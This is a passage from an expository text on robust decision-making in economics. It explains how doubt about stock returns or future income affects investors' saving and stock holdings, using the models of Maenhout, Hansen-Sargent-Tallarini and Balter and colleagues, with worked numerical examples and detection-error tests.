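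The payment exists only in the investor's planning problem, so the fixed-budget rate is easier to interpret. It is the spending rate of someone who takes the worst-case model literally. Because Maenhout's investor behaves like one with recursive preferences, the priced rate of 2.33% is also the spending rate of someone who fully trusts the estimates and has a risk aversion of 6 and a ψ of one third. A power-utility investor with γ = 6, and therefore ψ = 1/6, would hold the same portfolio but spend 2.42%.

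### An investor who saves less

Balter and colleagues also solve the case of γ = 0.8, for which power utility implies ψ = 1.25. They raise the discount rate to 3%. At 2%, the formula would give a negative spending rate. The investor could then always do better by postponing spending, so the problem would have no solution.

An investor with γ = 0.8 who trusts the estimates puts 362% of wealth into stocks. With $100,000, this investor borrows about $262,000 and holds $362,000 of stocks. The portfolio's risk-adjusted return is 14.1%, which makes the reward for waiting so high that the investor holds back 13.9% of wealth and spends only 0.23%, or about $230 a year.

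Setting θ to 0.8 halves the worst-case excess return to 3.70%, as in the example with γ = 3. The risky share also halves, to 181%, and the risk-adjusted return falls to 4.1%. Waiting now earns much less, so the investor holds back only 1.3%, and spending rises to 2.73% of wealth, or about $2,730. Under priced entropy, spending rises to 1.90%.

The same worst-case return therefore halves spending in the first example and multiplies it by twelve in the second. The second example is extreme because the investor borrows. This investor has no safe reserve before or after starting to doubt returns, and uses the money taken out of stocks to repay debt.

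The change of direction at γ = 1 also occurs over a fixed period and with several stocks. Garces and Shen (2024), in *Robust optimal investment and consumption strategies with portfolio constraints and stochastic environment*, study a power-utility investor in this setting who uses the priced version. They prove that if the investor can't sell stocks short and the market's parameters follow a known path, more doubt lowers spending when γ is above 1 and raises it when γ is below 1. They also allow for minimum and maximum spending rates, which can hide the effect of doubt. If the baseline investor had to spend at least 2% of wealth a year, spending would fall from 3.52% to 2% as doubt grew, and then stop falling.

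### Separating patience from caution

Power utility ties ψ to 1/γ, so these examples can't show which parameter determines whether saving rises or falls. Recursive preferences can, because they split the decision into two steps. The investor first reduces the uncertain future to a sure equivalent, the guaranteed level of future utility that would be just as good. This step depends on the investor's dislike of risk and ambiguity. The investor then weighs the sure equivalent against spending today, and ψ determines how willing the investor is to substitute one for the other.

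In the first step, doubt about returns lowers the sure equivalent of any wealth carried forward. The second step determines whether the investor responds by spending more or less today. Flynn and colleagues prove this for a large class of preferences and markets, provided that the investor lives off wealth and behaves the same way at every level of it. Under maxmin, adding models to the investor's set lowers spending if ψ is below 1 and raises it if ψ is above 1. Stronger ambiguity aversion in the smooth model, riskier returns and higher risk aversion have the same effects. The direction of the change in spending depends only on ψ, although risk aversion affects its size.

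With recursive preferences in Merton's market, the risky share is the same as before. The spending rate is the risk-adjusted return minus ψ times the amount by which that return exceeds δ, where ψ can now take any value. The following table varies only ψ, holding γ = 3, θ = 3 and δ = 2%.

| ψ | Full trust | Doubt, fixed budget | Doubt, priced entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.52% | 1.74% | 2.33% |
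| 1/2 | 3.14% | 1.81% | 2.25% |
| 1 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 1.5 | 0.86% | 2.19% | 1.75% |

In every row, doubt reduces the risky share from 96.5% to 48.2%. An investor with ψ = 1.5 is as averse to risk and as worried about the model as the baseline investor, yet doubt more than doubles this investor's spending. If the investor with γ = 0.8 had a ψ of one third instead of 1.25, doubt under a fixed budget would lower spending from 10.4% of wealth to 3.7%, again as the theory predicts.

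Maenhout solved the problem of a robust investor with recursive preferences in the same paper that introduced the portfolio rule. *Robust optimal consumption, investment and reinsurance for recursive preferences* (2025) extends this combination of robustness and recursive preferences to reinsurance decisions over a fixed period, and again obtains explicit formulas for spending and investment.

For an infinite horizon, *Consumption and Investment in Incomplete Markets with Epstein-Zin Preferences in Infinite Horizon* (2026) requires (1 − γ)/(1 − 1/ψ) to be positive, so that the utility from spending today and the utility from the future have compatible signs. This means γ and ψ cannot both be above 1 or both be below 1. The combinations that best separate the effects of the two parameters, such as γ = 3 with ψ = 1.5, violate the condition. The direction of the effect on saving does not depend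 on lifting this restriction, because Flynn and colleagues prove their result for any finite number of periods.

Future income can lower the threshold below 1. Suppose the person in the two-period example has $75 now and will receive $25 next year. A lower interest rate reduces what their savings earn, but it also makes next year's $25 worth more in today's money, so they lose less than someone who holds the full $100 now. If the return starts at zero, lowering it reduces this person's spending now only if ψ is below 1/2.

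This shift requires a change in the safe rate, and robust investors in Maenhout's model doubt only the return on stocks. If their wages are certain and they can borrow against them, the wages are worth as much as before, and the threshold remains at 1. (Doubts about the wages themselves are a separate source of saving.)

### What estimates of ψ can settle

Economists usually estimate ψ by measuring how much faster spending grows when the rate of return rises. Flynn and colleagues report that these estimates range from above 1 to significantly negative. The range includes values for which doubt raises saving and values for which it lowers saving.

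The negative estimates suggest that measurement is part of the problem. A negative ψ would mean that people shift spending towards the present when waiting becomes more rewarding, even after compensation for any change in their wealth, and the preferences in these models rule that out. Flynn and colleagues point to borrowing limits as one reason the usual measure can differ from the true ψ. A household that would like to borrow but can't may spend its income each year, and in that case the growth of its spending is weak evidence of its willingness to wait.

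Some economists infer ψ indirectly, by finding the value that makes a model fit other facts. Flynn and colleagues describe two influential cases that favour values above 1. In Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron's 2004 model of long-run growth risk, a ψ above 1 helps to produce a high reward for holding stocks along with a low and stable safe rate, and a value below 1 often reverses these results. Greg Kaplan and Giovanni Violante (2014) needed a ψ above 1 for the households in their model to hold large amounts of illiquid wealth and to respond to tax rebates as real households do. This kind of evidence depends on the model being right, so the argument for a high ψ weakens if something else explains the high return on stocks.

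Flynn and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to observe whether investors who live off their wealth spend less or more after bad news about future returns. For these investors, ψ alone determines the direction of the response, so a fall in spending would show that ψ is below 1 without an estimate of its exact value. The same observation would come close to answering the question about robust investors, because stronger doubt moves spending in the same direction as bad news. The difficulty is finding news that worsens the outlook for returns without also threatening people's wages.

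Until such evidence exists, the claim that robustness raises saving depends on an assumption about ψ. Power utility with γ above 1 forces ψ below 1, so doubt about returns always raises saving in models that use it. In a model with the ψ that Bansal and Yaron prefer, doubt would lower saving.

When the investor doubts only the expected return on a single risky asset, the risky share falls without any such assumption. With constant investment opportunities, neither ψ nor the discount rate appears in the formula for the risky share. Balter and colleagues find that the share also stays below Merton's when the opponent faces only a lifetime limit and can vary the distortion over time. They find this for γ both above and below 1, even though spending moves in opposite directions in the two cases.

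A reserve can therefore grow even when doubt makes the investor spend more. With γ = 3 and ψ = 1.5, the investor who trusts the estimates holds enough in the safe asset to cover about four years of spending. With θ = 3 and a fixed budget, annual spending is two and a half times as high, but the safe asset would cover almost twenty-four years at that rate.

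## Saving against doubts about future income

The investors considered so far live entirely off their wealth, but most people depend mainly on future wages, and their wage forecasts can be wrong too. Doubt about returns raises saving only when ψ is low enough, because an investor who plans for lower returns also expects less reward for saving. Doubt about wages raises saving without this offsetting effect, because a consumer who plans for lower wages expects to be poorer later, while each dollar saved still earns as much as before.

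*Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) introduced the model that economists usually start from when they study doubts about future income. The consumer in the model can borrow and save freely at a fixed interest rate. The consumer trusts that rate but does not fully trust the forecast of earnings.

### A consumer with no ordinary reason to save

In economists' standard explanation, people save more when future income is uncertain because the uncertainty raises the expected value of an extra dollar later. Suppose a person will spend either $20,000 or $60,000 next year, with equal chances. Under logarithmic utility, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to one divided by spending, so its average over the two outcomes equals its value at a certain $30,000. Average spending is $40,000, so the uncertainty raises the value of an extra dollar next year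 as much as a certain $10,000 drop in spending would, and the person saves more. This precautionary motive requires convex marginal utility, meaning that the value of an extra dollar rises faster and faster as spending falls.

Hansen and colleagues used quadratic utility to remove the motive to save because of risk. Their consumer has a bliss level of spending b and loses utility equal to (b − c)² when spending is c. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to b − c, so it falls in a straight line as spending rises, and its average at $20,000 and $60,000 of spending equals its value at $40,000. Risk still makes this consumer worse off, but it doesn't change how much they save, so any precautionary saving in the model must come from doubt.

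A consumer with quadratic utility can solve the saving problem in two steps, first working out the best plan as if all future income were known, then replacing the unknown income with forecasts. Hansen and Sargent (2004) explain in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* that doubt changes only the second step, where the consumer uses forecasts from the worst-case model, in which expected income is lower.

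### A household that doubts its forecast

QuantEcon's online lecture *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* gives an example in which the discount factor β is 0.95, so utility next year counts 95% as much as utility this year. The interest rate r is 5.26%, which makes β(1 + r) equal to 1. Two shocks hit income each period, a permanent one with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a one-period one with a standard deviation of 0.30.

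Let a period be a year and a unit of money be $10,000, so that the shocks are $1,500 and $3,000. Suppose a household has no savings, a permanent income of $40,000 a year and a bliss level of $50,000. At this interest rate, a permanent income is worth twenty times its yearly amount. The household's lifetime wealth is therefore $800,000, which is $200,000 less than it would need to spend $50,000 a year forever.

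If the household trusts its forecast, it spends its income of $40,000 and saves nothing. Its spending is then $10,000 below bliss, or 5% of the $200,000 wealth gap. If it doubts the forecast, the fictitious opponent can lower the expected value of each shock, at a penalty of −1/s times the square of the cut in standard deviations. The income-doubt parameter s is zero for a trusting household and more negative for a more doubtful one. Solving the model with β(1 + r) = 1 gives

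spending gap / wealth gap = r / (1 + r + sH),

where H is the variance of the yearly surprise in lifetime wealth. A typical permanent shock changes lifetime wealth by 20 × 0.15 = 3 units and a typical temporary shock by 0.30, so H is 9 + 0.09 = 9.09.

With s = −0.05, the ratio is 0.0526/0.598, or 8.8%. The household now spends $32,400, which is $17,600 below bliss, and saves $7,600 in the first year.

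The worst-case model behind this plan lowers next year's expected permanent income by about $400 and expected temporary income by about $80. Together these cuts reduce lifetime wealth by $8,000, equal to what the $7,600 of savings will have grown to by then. If permanent income kept falling by $400 a year, the household could keep spending $32,400 indefinitely.

The opponent concentrates on permanent income because the household can spread a temporary loss over many years. A temporary loss of $1,000 lowers a trusting household's spending by only $50 a year, while a permanent loss of $1,000 a year lowers it by the full $1,000. In QuantEcon's example, permanent shocks account for 99% of the variance of spending surprises, even though they are half the size of the temporary ones.

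In the worst case the household plans for, bad shocks also last longer. The opponent cuts expected income in proportion to the household's spending gap, because an extra dollar is worth more to a household further below bliss. A bad shock widens the gap, so the opponent cuts expected income by more the following year, and further losses follow.

### Doubt acts like patience

Hansen and colleagues proved that data on spending and saving alone can't distinguish doubt about future income from patience. The theorem holds in two directions, which many summaries confuse.

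In one direction, the starting point is a trusting consumer whose β satisfies β(1 + r) = 1. A doubting consumer chooses exactly the same spending and saving if their own discount factor is

β + s × v × β/(1 − β),

where v is the variance of yearly surprises in the trusting consumer's spending. In the example v is 0.15² + (0.05 × 0.30)² = 0.0227. For s = −0.05 the formula gives 0.928. The doubting consumer would save more than the trusting one if both were equally patient, so making them less patient brings their saving back down.

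Conversely, a doubting consumer with β(1 + r) = 1 behaves the same way as a more patient trusting consumer. In the example, the doubting household's saving shrinks its expected spending gap by 4% a year under the reference model. A trusting consumer's expected gap is multiplied each year by 1/(discount factor × 1.0526), which equals 0.960 when the discount factor is 0.990.

QuantEcon's plot of this relationship shows about 0.967 instead, because it puts a different variance of spending surprises into the formula. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* uses the doubting consumer's variance, which is 0.0704 in the example, while the plot uses the trusting consumer's, which is 0.0227. The doubting consumer's variance is about three times as large because that consumer reacts more strongly to news about income.

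The next table applies both directions to the household with an income of $40,000.

| Doubt, s | Discount factor | First-year spending | First-year saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | $40,000 | $0 |
| −0.05 | 0.928 | $40,000 | $0 |
| −0.05 | 0.950 | $32,400 | $7,600 |
| 0 | 0.990 | $32,400 | $7,600 |
| 0 | 0.928 | $44,400 | −$4,400 |

In the best-known version of the theorem, the doubting consumer has a lower discount factor, which measures how much impatience is needed to cancel the effect of doubt. This makes it easy to misquote the theorem as saying that doubt resembles impatience, and people often do. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, describes the robust model as equivalent to a standard one with a lower discount factor. If that were right, the doubting household would behave like the one in the last row, which borrows $4,400 to spend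 more than it earns.

A consumer plans so that this year's spending gap equals the discount factor times (1 + r) times the gap expected next year. The doubting consumer in the second row forms that expectation with the worst-case model, in which the gap grows by a factor of 1.023 a year. Their discount factor must be 0.95/1.023, or 0.928, to cancel this growth and give them the same plan as the trusting consumer.

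### What spending data can and cannot reveal

Because of this equivalence, Hansen and colleagues could not estimate doubt from spending and investment. They fitted the version of their model in which the consumer has no doubts to quarterly US data from 1970 to 1996, then worked out which combinations of doubt and impatience would fit equally well. They used asset prices to choose among these combinations, because asset prices depend on how the consumer values future outcomes as well as on the consumer's spending.

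QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* checks the equivalence numerically. It solves the problem separately for four consumers, from fully trusting to very doubtful, each with the discount factor that the theorem assigns. Their spending rules agree to at least eleven decimal places. Moving a doubtful consumer's discount factor by 1% changes the rule substantially, so the rules don't agree simply because they are insensitive to patience.

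Two consumers can follow the same spending plan even though one trusts the income forecast and the other plans against a worst case. Suppose a permanent shock lowers income by $1,000. Both consumers cut spending by $1,000 today. The trusting consumer expects spending to stay $1,000 lower. In the doubting consumer's worst-case model, with s = −0.05 and a discount factor of 0.928, the cut grows to about $1,260 after ten years and $1,580 after twenty.

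Someone who fully trusts the forecast but has an extra aversion to risk in future utility would also make the same choices as the doubting consumer. Luo and Young (2010) found that consumption and saving data can't separate this extra risk aversion, robustness and the discount factor, in any combination, even when consumers pay limited attention to their finances. A large reserve is therefore weak evidence that its owner doubts a model, because the owner might instead be patient or dislike risk.

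If researchers fix the discount factor, doubt visibly changes spending, but it makes the model fit US data less well. The doubting household with β = 0.95 cuts spending by $1,760 after a permanent income loss of $1,000, because it also saves more against further losses. Luo and Young (2016), in *Induced uncertainty, market price of risk, and the dynamics of consumption*, point out that aggregate US spending responds less than one-for-one to permanent changes in income, so even the trusting model predicts too large a response. Hansen and colleagues therefore needed to add habits, which make people judge their spending against what they are used to, and the data strongly favoured this version of their model.

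### The breakdown point

The model limits how large doubt can be. In the formula for the household's spending gap, sH reaches −1 when s = −1/9.09, or about −0.110. The robust problem has no solution for any s below this breakdown point.

The opponent's penalty and the damage from a distortion both grow with the square of the distortion's size. When s is close to zero, the penalty is larger, so the opponent stops at a finite distortion. Beyond the breakdown point, the damage is larger, so the opponent can always do more harm by distorting further. Every plan then has an unlimited worst-case loss, and the consumer has no basis for choosing among them.

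QuantEcon derives the same limit by considering consumers who are just impatient enough to offset their doubt. As s falls from zero to −0.110, the growth factor of the spending gap in their worst-case model rises from 1 to 1.0526, which is 1 plus the interest rate. The utility loss is the square of the gap, so it grows faster than the gap. When the gap's growth factor reaches 1.0526, the loss grows too fast for the discounted sum of future losses to be finite.

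The household's plan stops making economic sense before this limit. At s = −0.08, the household with β = 0.95 spends only $17,700 of its $40,000 income. When s is below about −0.093, its planned spending is negative, which quadratic utility allows. The comparison with a patient consumer becomes less plausible even earlier, because below about −0.056 the equivalent trusting consumer must have a discount factor above 1 and so care more about next year than about this one.

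The breakdown point depends on how volatile income is. Doubling both shocks would quadruple H and move the breakdown point to about −0.028. A given s therefore represents much stronger doubt for someone with unstable earnings.

It also depends on the units of money, so values of s from different studies are not directly comparable. QuantEcon's US calibration, based on estimates by Hansen and colleagues, uses an s of −0.0000002. That looks negligible beside −0.05, but each value is about 45% of the way to the breakdown point in its own model. (Detection-error probabilities avoid this problem and can set a tighter limit.)

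### What happens to wealth

If the reference model is right, the losses the doubting household prepares for do not occur on average, so its savings build up. With β = 0.95 and s = −0.05, expected savings are as follows.

| Years from the start | Expected savings | Expected spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $32,400 |
| 1 | $8,000 | $33,100 |
| 10 | $67,000 | $38,300 |
| 20 | $112,000 | $42,200 |

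A trusting household with the same β has expected savings of zero throughout and expected spending of $40,000. The doubting household overtakes it in spending after about fourteen years, when the interest on its savings is enough to pay for the difference.

Expected savings approach $200,000, the level at which income and interest together pay for the bliss level of consumption, $50,000. The opponent then has no gap between actual and bliss consumption to exploit, and the household stops adding to the reserve. This result depends on assuming a bliss level, so it is not evidence that savers with doubts about future income would generally stop saving at some point.

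In QuantEcon's US calibration, doubt has the same effect on saving as raising the quarterly discount factor from 0.9971 to 0.9995. The expected spending gap then shrinks by about 0.24% a quarter, so it takes roughly seventy years to halve, compared with seventeen years in the household example.

The upward drift in savings also requires the household's patience to match the interest rate. If the doubting household's discount factor is 0.928, its impatience cancels the extra saving every year, and its expected savings stay at zero. In most models where people differ in patience but face the same interest rate, the most patient eventually own all the wealth. QuantEcon's economy of doubtful consumers is an exception because its less patient consumers are also more doubtful, by just enough to offset their impatience. Their savings therefore follow the same path as everyone else's when they receive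 the same income. There is no reason to expect real people's doubt and impatience to offset each other so precisely, so the result is better read as a warning about inference than as a prediction about who becomes rich.

One household's drift may not carry over to a whole economy. Luo and Young (2013), in *Consumption, Market Price of Risk, and Wealth Accumulation under Induced Uncertainty*, studied an economy of consumers who doubt their future income, face a risk of death and observe their wealth imperfectly. Doubt gives these consumers a reason to save but also makes them spend more of any increase in income. In equilibrium, the two effects cancel if incomes do not grow, but if incomes grow, total wealth can be higher or lower than it would be without doubt.

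### Adding stocks to the choice

Consumers in these models can save only in a safe asset, so the models can't show how doubt about total resources affects the split between safe and risky assets. In Luo's *Robustly Strategic Consumption-Portfolio Rules with Informational Frictions*, the consumer has uninsurable wages and can invest in stocks. The consumer doubts the model of total wealth, which combines the value of future wages with the return on stocks.

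Luo uses exponential utility, under which a person's attitude to a gamble of a given dollar size does not depend on wealth. A parameter A, absolute risk aversion, measures how strongly the person dislikes such gambles. Doubt multiplies it by 1 + d, where d is zero for someone who trusts the model. Leaving aside a further assumption about limited attention, the two main results are

stock holding = (μ − r) / (rA(1 + d)σ²) − ρσ_L/σ

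precautionary saving = ½ × rA(1 + d)(1 − ρ²)σ_L².

As before, μ − r is the expected excess return on stocks and σ is their volatility. σ_L is the volatility of the value of lifetime earnings, and ρ is the correlation between that value and stock returns. The stock holding is an amount of money, not a share of wealth.

The first term of the stock holding is the amount the consumer buys for the expected return on stocks. The second adjusts for wages. If wages tend to fall when stocks do, ρ is positive and the consumer holds less stock, because losses on stocks would add to the loss of earnings. Doubt shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. It also raises precautionary saving, and both changes increase the consumer's safe holdings.

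The table below uses Luo's settings of a 2% interest rate, a 6% excess return, a volatility of 15.6% and a correlation of 0.18, with a small allowance for limited attention. Luo reports the two middle rows, and the other two follow from the same formulas. Amounts are in units of income, scaled so that a typical yearly earnings shock is 0.1.

| Risk aversion, A | Doubt, d | Stock holding | Precautionary saving |
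|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 74.8 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 26.4 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 14.4 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 10.3 | 1.89 |

Starting from the values in the second row, doubling doubt (d) raises precautionary saving by 60%, while doubling risk aversion (A) raises it by 100%. Stock holdings also fall further when risk aversion doubles. Luo proves the general result that both saving and stock holdings respond more to a given percentage change in A than to the same percentage change in d. This is because A multiplies all of A(1 + d), while d affects only part of it.

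This comparison is little guide to whether doubt or risk aversion matters more in practice, because a 10% increase in one is not naturally equivalent to a 10% increase in the other. Removing doubt entirely would have a large effect here. Doubt accounts for three fifths of the precautionary saving in the second row, and without it the consumer would hold almost three times as much stock.

In Luo's model, the equivalence between doubt and patience holds only when the consumer cannot buy stocks. Without stocks, and with A and d both at 1.5, a doubting consumer with a discount rate of about 3.7% saves like a trusting one with a discount rate of 2%. When stocks are available, a suitable discount rate still makes the two consumers spend alike, but the doubting one holds less stock because patience does not affect the portfolio. Someone who observed both saving and stock holdings could therefore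 tell doubt from patience.

Observing both saving and stockholdings would still not distinguish doubt from risk aversion. When the discount rate equals the interest rate, risk aversion A and doubt d affect the consumer's choices only through the product A(1 + d). A trusting consumer with an A of 3.75 would therefore save the same amount and hold the same stocks as the doubting consumer in the second row. Separating the two requires evidence from gambles with known odds, as it does for Maenhout's investor.

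Luo uses the model to study why less educated people own less stock than better educated people, even though stocks would partly insure them against lost earnings. Estimates put the correlation between earnings and stock returns at 0.1 to 0.3 for men with a college degree and about −0.25 for men who did not finish high school, so the less educated group should own more. If d is 3 for a less educated investor who gives little attention to finances, and 1.5 for a better educated one who gives more, the model produces holdings of 26.4 for the first and 27.7 for the second, which matches the order in the data. Luo assumes these differences in doubt and attention instead of measuring them, so the result shows only that doubt could help explain the pattern.

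## How much doubt is reasonable, and how losses add to it

Luo chose levels of doubt that reproduced the pattern in the data, and the baseline investor's θ of 3 was also chosen. An economist who can pick any level of doubt can justify almost any portfolio, from 96.5% in stocks to almost none. The usual way to limit the choice is to ask whether past data could already have ruled out the worst-case model. If so, it is hard to call planning for that model reasonable.

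### A test between two models

The baseline investor's reference model has an expected excess return of 7.39% a year, and the worst-case model with θ = 3 has 3.70%. Suppose a statistician sees 54 years of returns and must decide which model produced them. Both models have the same volatility, so the best rule is to pick the one whose expected return is closer to the average in the data. The dividing line is 5.54%, halfway between the two expected returns.

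If the reference model is right, the statistician makes a mistake whenever the 54-year average falls below 5.54%, which is 1.85 points less than its expected value. The standard error of the average is 2.17 points, so a mistake requires a shortfall of at least 0.85 standard errors, which has a 19.8% chance of happening. If the worst-case model is right, the chance of a mistake is the same.

The detection-error probability is the average of these two chances of picking the wrong model. It is 50% when the models are identical, because the statistician can only guess, and it approaches zero as they move apart. When the opponent makes the same distortion u at every moment and the data cover T years, Balter and colleagues give the formula

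detection-error probability = Φ(−u√T / 2),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With θ = 3, u is 0.231, and 54 years of data again give 19.8%.

The usual rule is that an investor may reasonably fear a model if a statistician who had to choose between it and the reference model would be wrong at least 20% of the time. QuantEcon traces this threshold to Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini. The baseline investor's θ of 3 is almost exactly at the limit. A θ of 6 gives an error probability of 13% and a θ of 12 gives 9%, so both are too extreme.

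For a constant cut in the expected return, the 20% floor on the detection-error probability permits a worst case 1.68 standard errors below the estimate, however long the record is, so it works much like an ordinary confidence interval. The detection-error probability is more useful when two models differ in more than an average, because the statistician can still pick the model under which the data are more probable.

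### Longer records leave less room for doubt

QuantEcon applies the test to the consumer who doubts an income forecast and is just impatient enough to offset that doubt. In the reference model, the gap between this consumer's spending and the bliss level fluctuates without a trend. In the worst-case model, the gap grows by 3.1% a period when the income-doubt parameter s is −0.066. QuantEcon simulated 10,000 histories from each model and counted how often the test picked the wrong model.

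| Number of observations | Detection-error probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 41% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 80 | 15% |
| 160 | 2% |

The consumer's doubt is equally strong in every row. With 20 observations, that doubt easily meets the floor, but with 160, almost any statistician would notice that the worst-case model was wrong.

The probability falls faster here than for stock returns. If the opponent applied the same distortion in every period, going from 20 to 160 observations would lower the probability only from 41% to 27%. In the income model, the opponent's cuts grow as the spending gap widens, and a long history makes them easy to detect.

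Unlike s, the detection-error probability does not depend on the units of money. The length of the record determines whether a floor on this probability limits doubt more tightly than the breakdown point does. With 40 observations, doubt just short of the breakdown point has a detection-error probability of 20.3%, so the floor rules out almost nothing more. With 160 observations, the floor rules out much weaker doubts.

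For the baseline investor, Balter and colleagues assume 65 years of data instead of 54. The largest θ that meets the floor is then about 2.5, and the risky share is 53%. With 255 years of data from an unchanging market, the risky share would rise to about 75%, still well below the 96.5% that an investor with no doubts would hold.

### A budget that carries over

So far the stock investor has doubted only the average return. Balter and colleagues study an investor who also doubts Merton's assumption that returns are independent over time.

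They give the opponent a single entropy budget for the investor's whole lifetime and let the opponent decide when to use it. The unused part works like the balance of an account:

yearly change in balance = δ × (balance − u²/2) + g × (surprise in the stock return).

The remaining budget grows at the investor's discount rate δ, and each distortion u reduces it. The last term lets the opponent shift part of the budget between good and bad outcomes. The surprise averages zero under the worst-case model, so the opponent can't enlarge the budget this way. A negative g leaves more of the budget after a loss and less after a gain.

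If the opponent must set g to zero and keep the balance constant, u²/2 always equals the balance. The expected return is then lower by the same amount at every moment, as in Maenhout's rule, and the investor in effect doubts only the average return.

An opponent who is free to choose g does better. With γ = 3, losing 1% of wealth lowers utility four times as much after wealth has halved, so a unit of entropy does more harm to an investor who has suffered losses. The opponent moves entropy towards bad outcomes until an extra unit would do equal harm everywhere. After a fall in stock prices, the investor therefore plans for a lower expected return, moves a larger share of wealth into the safe asset and, with γ above 1, spends a smaller fraction of wealth. After a rise, all three changes reverse.

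When stock prices fall, stocks make up a smaller share of wealth. Merton's investor, who has no doubts, buys more to restore that share. The investor with the running budget aims for a lower share than before, and so buys less than Merton's investor or even sells.

Wealth itself still does not determine the risky share. Two investors with the same budget and preferences hold the same share even if one is a hundred times richer. But if two investors now have $100,000 each, the one who started with more will hold less in stocks. This follows because, as Balter and colleagues prove, the harm from an extra unit of entropy stays constant over the investor's lifetime. The balance depends on how far wealth has moved from its starting level, until the balance reaches zero or its maximum.

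Keeping a balance also gives the investor a plan that remains worth following, which a lifetime budget alone does not guarantee. The opponent decides in advance how much of the balance to carry into each outcome, so after a loss it can use only the amount it set aside for a loss.

### Why cautious investors fear persistent returns

In the worst-case model for an investor with γ above 1, bad returns make further bad returns more likely. Balter and colleagues explain that such an investor fears this pattern because it is the opposite of the one they would most like, in which returns tend to reverse. Stocks then provide intertemporal hedging, meaning that they pay off when future investment opportunities worsen. High returns come just as expected future returns fall, and losses come with a better outlook.

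In *Strategic Asset Allocation in a Continuous Time VAR Model*, Campbell, Chacko and colleagues let the expected excess return on stocks vary over time and find that cautious long-term investors who trust the model hold a large amount of extra stock as a hedge.

For an investor with γ above 1, the opponent removes this benefit by making returns persist. Stocks then lose money just as the outlook worsens, which adds to the investor's risk instead of hedging it. The investor therefore holds fewer stocks than the lower expected return alone would justify. The larger safe reserve is a precaution but not an intertemporal hedge, because the safe asset pays the same whatever happens to stocks.

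An investor with γ below 1 instead prefers assets that pay off when opportunities improve, because they provide more money to invest at better returns. This investor fears that returns will reverse. The opponent keeps more of the budget for the period after a gain, and losses make the investor less pessimistic.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), losing 1% of wealth reduces utility by the same amount at any level of wealth, so the opponent gains nothing by moving entropy between outcomes. The investor also chooses a portfolio without considering how today's returns relate to tomorrow's opportunities. The investor still doubts the average return and holds fewer stocks, but doubt about whether returns are independent has no effect. Balter and colleagues point out that most applications of robust control in finance and macroeconomics use logarithmic utility because it makes the problem tractable.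 In this portfolio problem, it also removes the fear of misspecification altogether.

### How much larger the reserve becomes

For γ = 3, 65 years of data and a floor of 20%, Balter and colleagues find that the investor can reasonably allow a starting budget of 0.04. An investor who doubts only the average can allow 0.02. This is partly because an opponent who can save entropy for later distorts less at the start, which makes the distortion harder to detect in 65 years of data.

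With a budget of 0.02, the investor who doubts only the average holds about 55% of wealth in stocks. The investor who also doubts independence holds less than half as much. With $100,000, the first keeps about $45,000 in the safe asset and the second keeps more than $72,000. An investor who fully trusted the estimates would need a risk aversion above 10 to choose the second portfolio.

Doubling the budget is only part of the explanation. With the same budget, the opponent who can vary the distortion lowers today's expected return by less but still makes the investor hold less in stocks. The investor is preparing for larger cuts to expected returns after losses, when those cuts do the most harm.

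### One disastrous first year

Balter and colleagues simulated 100,000 histories to see how the budget changes over an investor's life. The investor has γ = 3 and a discount rate of 2%, and begins with half the maximum budget. At the maximum, the worst-case excess return is zero and the investor holds no stocks.

After 10 years, the balance is between zero and its maximum in every history. After 50 years, it has reached zero in about 10% of them, following long runs of good returns. Investors in those histories trust the reference model completely and hold Merton's portfolio from that point on. The balance does not reach its maximum in any history.

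A second group of simulated investors starts with a year in which stocks return about −24%, two standard deviations below the mean, and then faces the same shocks as the first group. Many more of them end up close to the maximum budget, and fewer regain full trust. The difference is still clear after 50 years.

The effect lasts because returns in the reference model are independent, so later returns don't tend to make up for the early loss. The unlucky investors' wealth, relative to where it started, stays lower than it would have been without the loss, and their opponents keep a larger budget. When Balter and colleagues repeat the exercise with γ = 0.8, the effect is weak and has almost disappeared after 50 years.

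The robust investor in the simulations never revises the reference model and becomes more pessimistic only because the worst plausible model has changed. By contrast, an investor who trusts the data would learn from the terrible year by adding it to the 54-year record. The average excess return would then fall from 7.39% to 6.81%, and the risky share from 96.5% to about 89%. Balter and colleagues offer the robust investor's behavior as an alternative to learning-based explanations of why people who have lived through poor returns take less risk.

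They also suggest why recent returns might affect young investors more. The balance reacts most strongly to returns when it is near the middle of its range. If young investors start there and older ones have spread out towards the extremes, a bad year changes young investors' plans more than older investors'. This explanation depends on the assumed starting point, which Balter and colleagues do not estimate from data.

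The simulations draw returns from the worst-case model, so they show what happens if the investor's fears are justified. If the reference model is right, stocks do better and the balance tends to fall further, so more investors would regain full trust than in the simulations.

### When investors leave the stock market

An investor who doubts only the average holds a constant share in stocks, so they stay in the market even after a run of losses. With the running budget, repeated losses can raise the balance to its maximum. The investor then sells all remaining stocks and never buys any again, because the balance stays at the maximum whatever happens afterwards.

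In the simulations, this requires unusual preferences. The table gives results for investors who are both more risk averse and more impatient than the baseline investor.

| Risk aversion, γ | Discount rate, δ | Starting budget | First year | Investors who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | half of maximum | normal | a handful within 50 years |
| 5 | 10% | half of maximum | disastrous | about 10% within 50 years |
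| 5 | 10% | 70% of maximum | normal | almost half within 50 years |
| 5 | 10% | 70% of maximum | disastrous | almost all within 50 years |
| 8 | 15% | not stated | normal | 60% within 30 years |

Impatience matters because the opponent's balance earns interest at rate δ. An impatient investor also spends faster, so wealth runs down even in ordinary years and the opponent has more reason to save entropy for later. Balter and colleagues accept that these values are extreme and that, at more reasonable discount rates, the balance grows too slowly to reach the maximum. The model is therefore better at explaining why losses make people hold fewer stocks than why some people hold none.

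### When the reference model already has reversals

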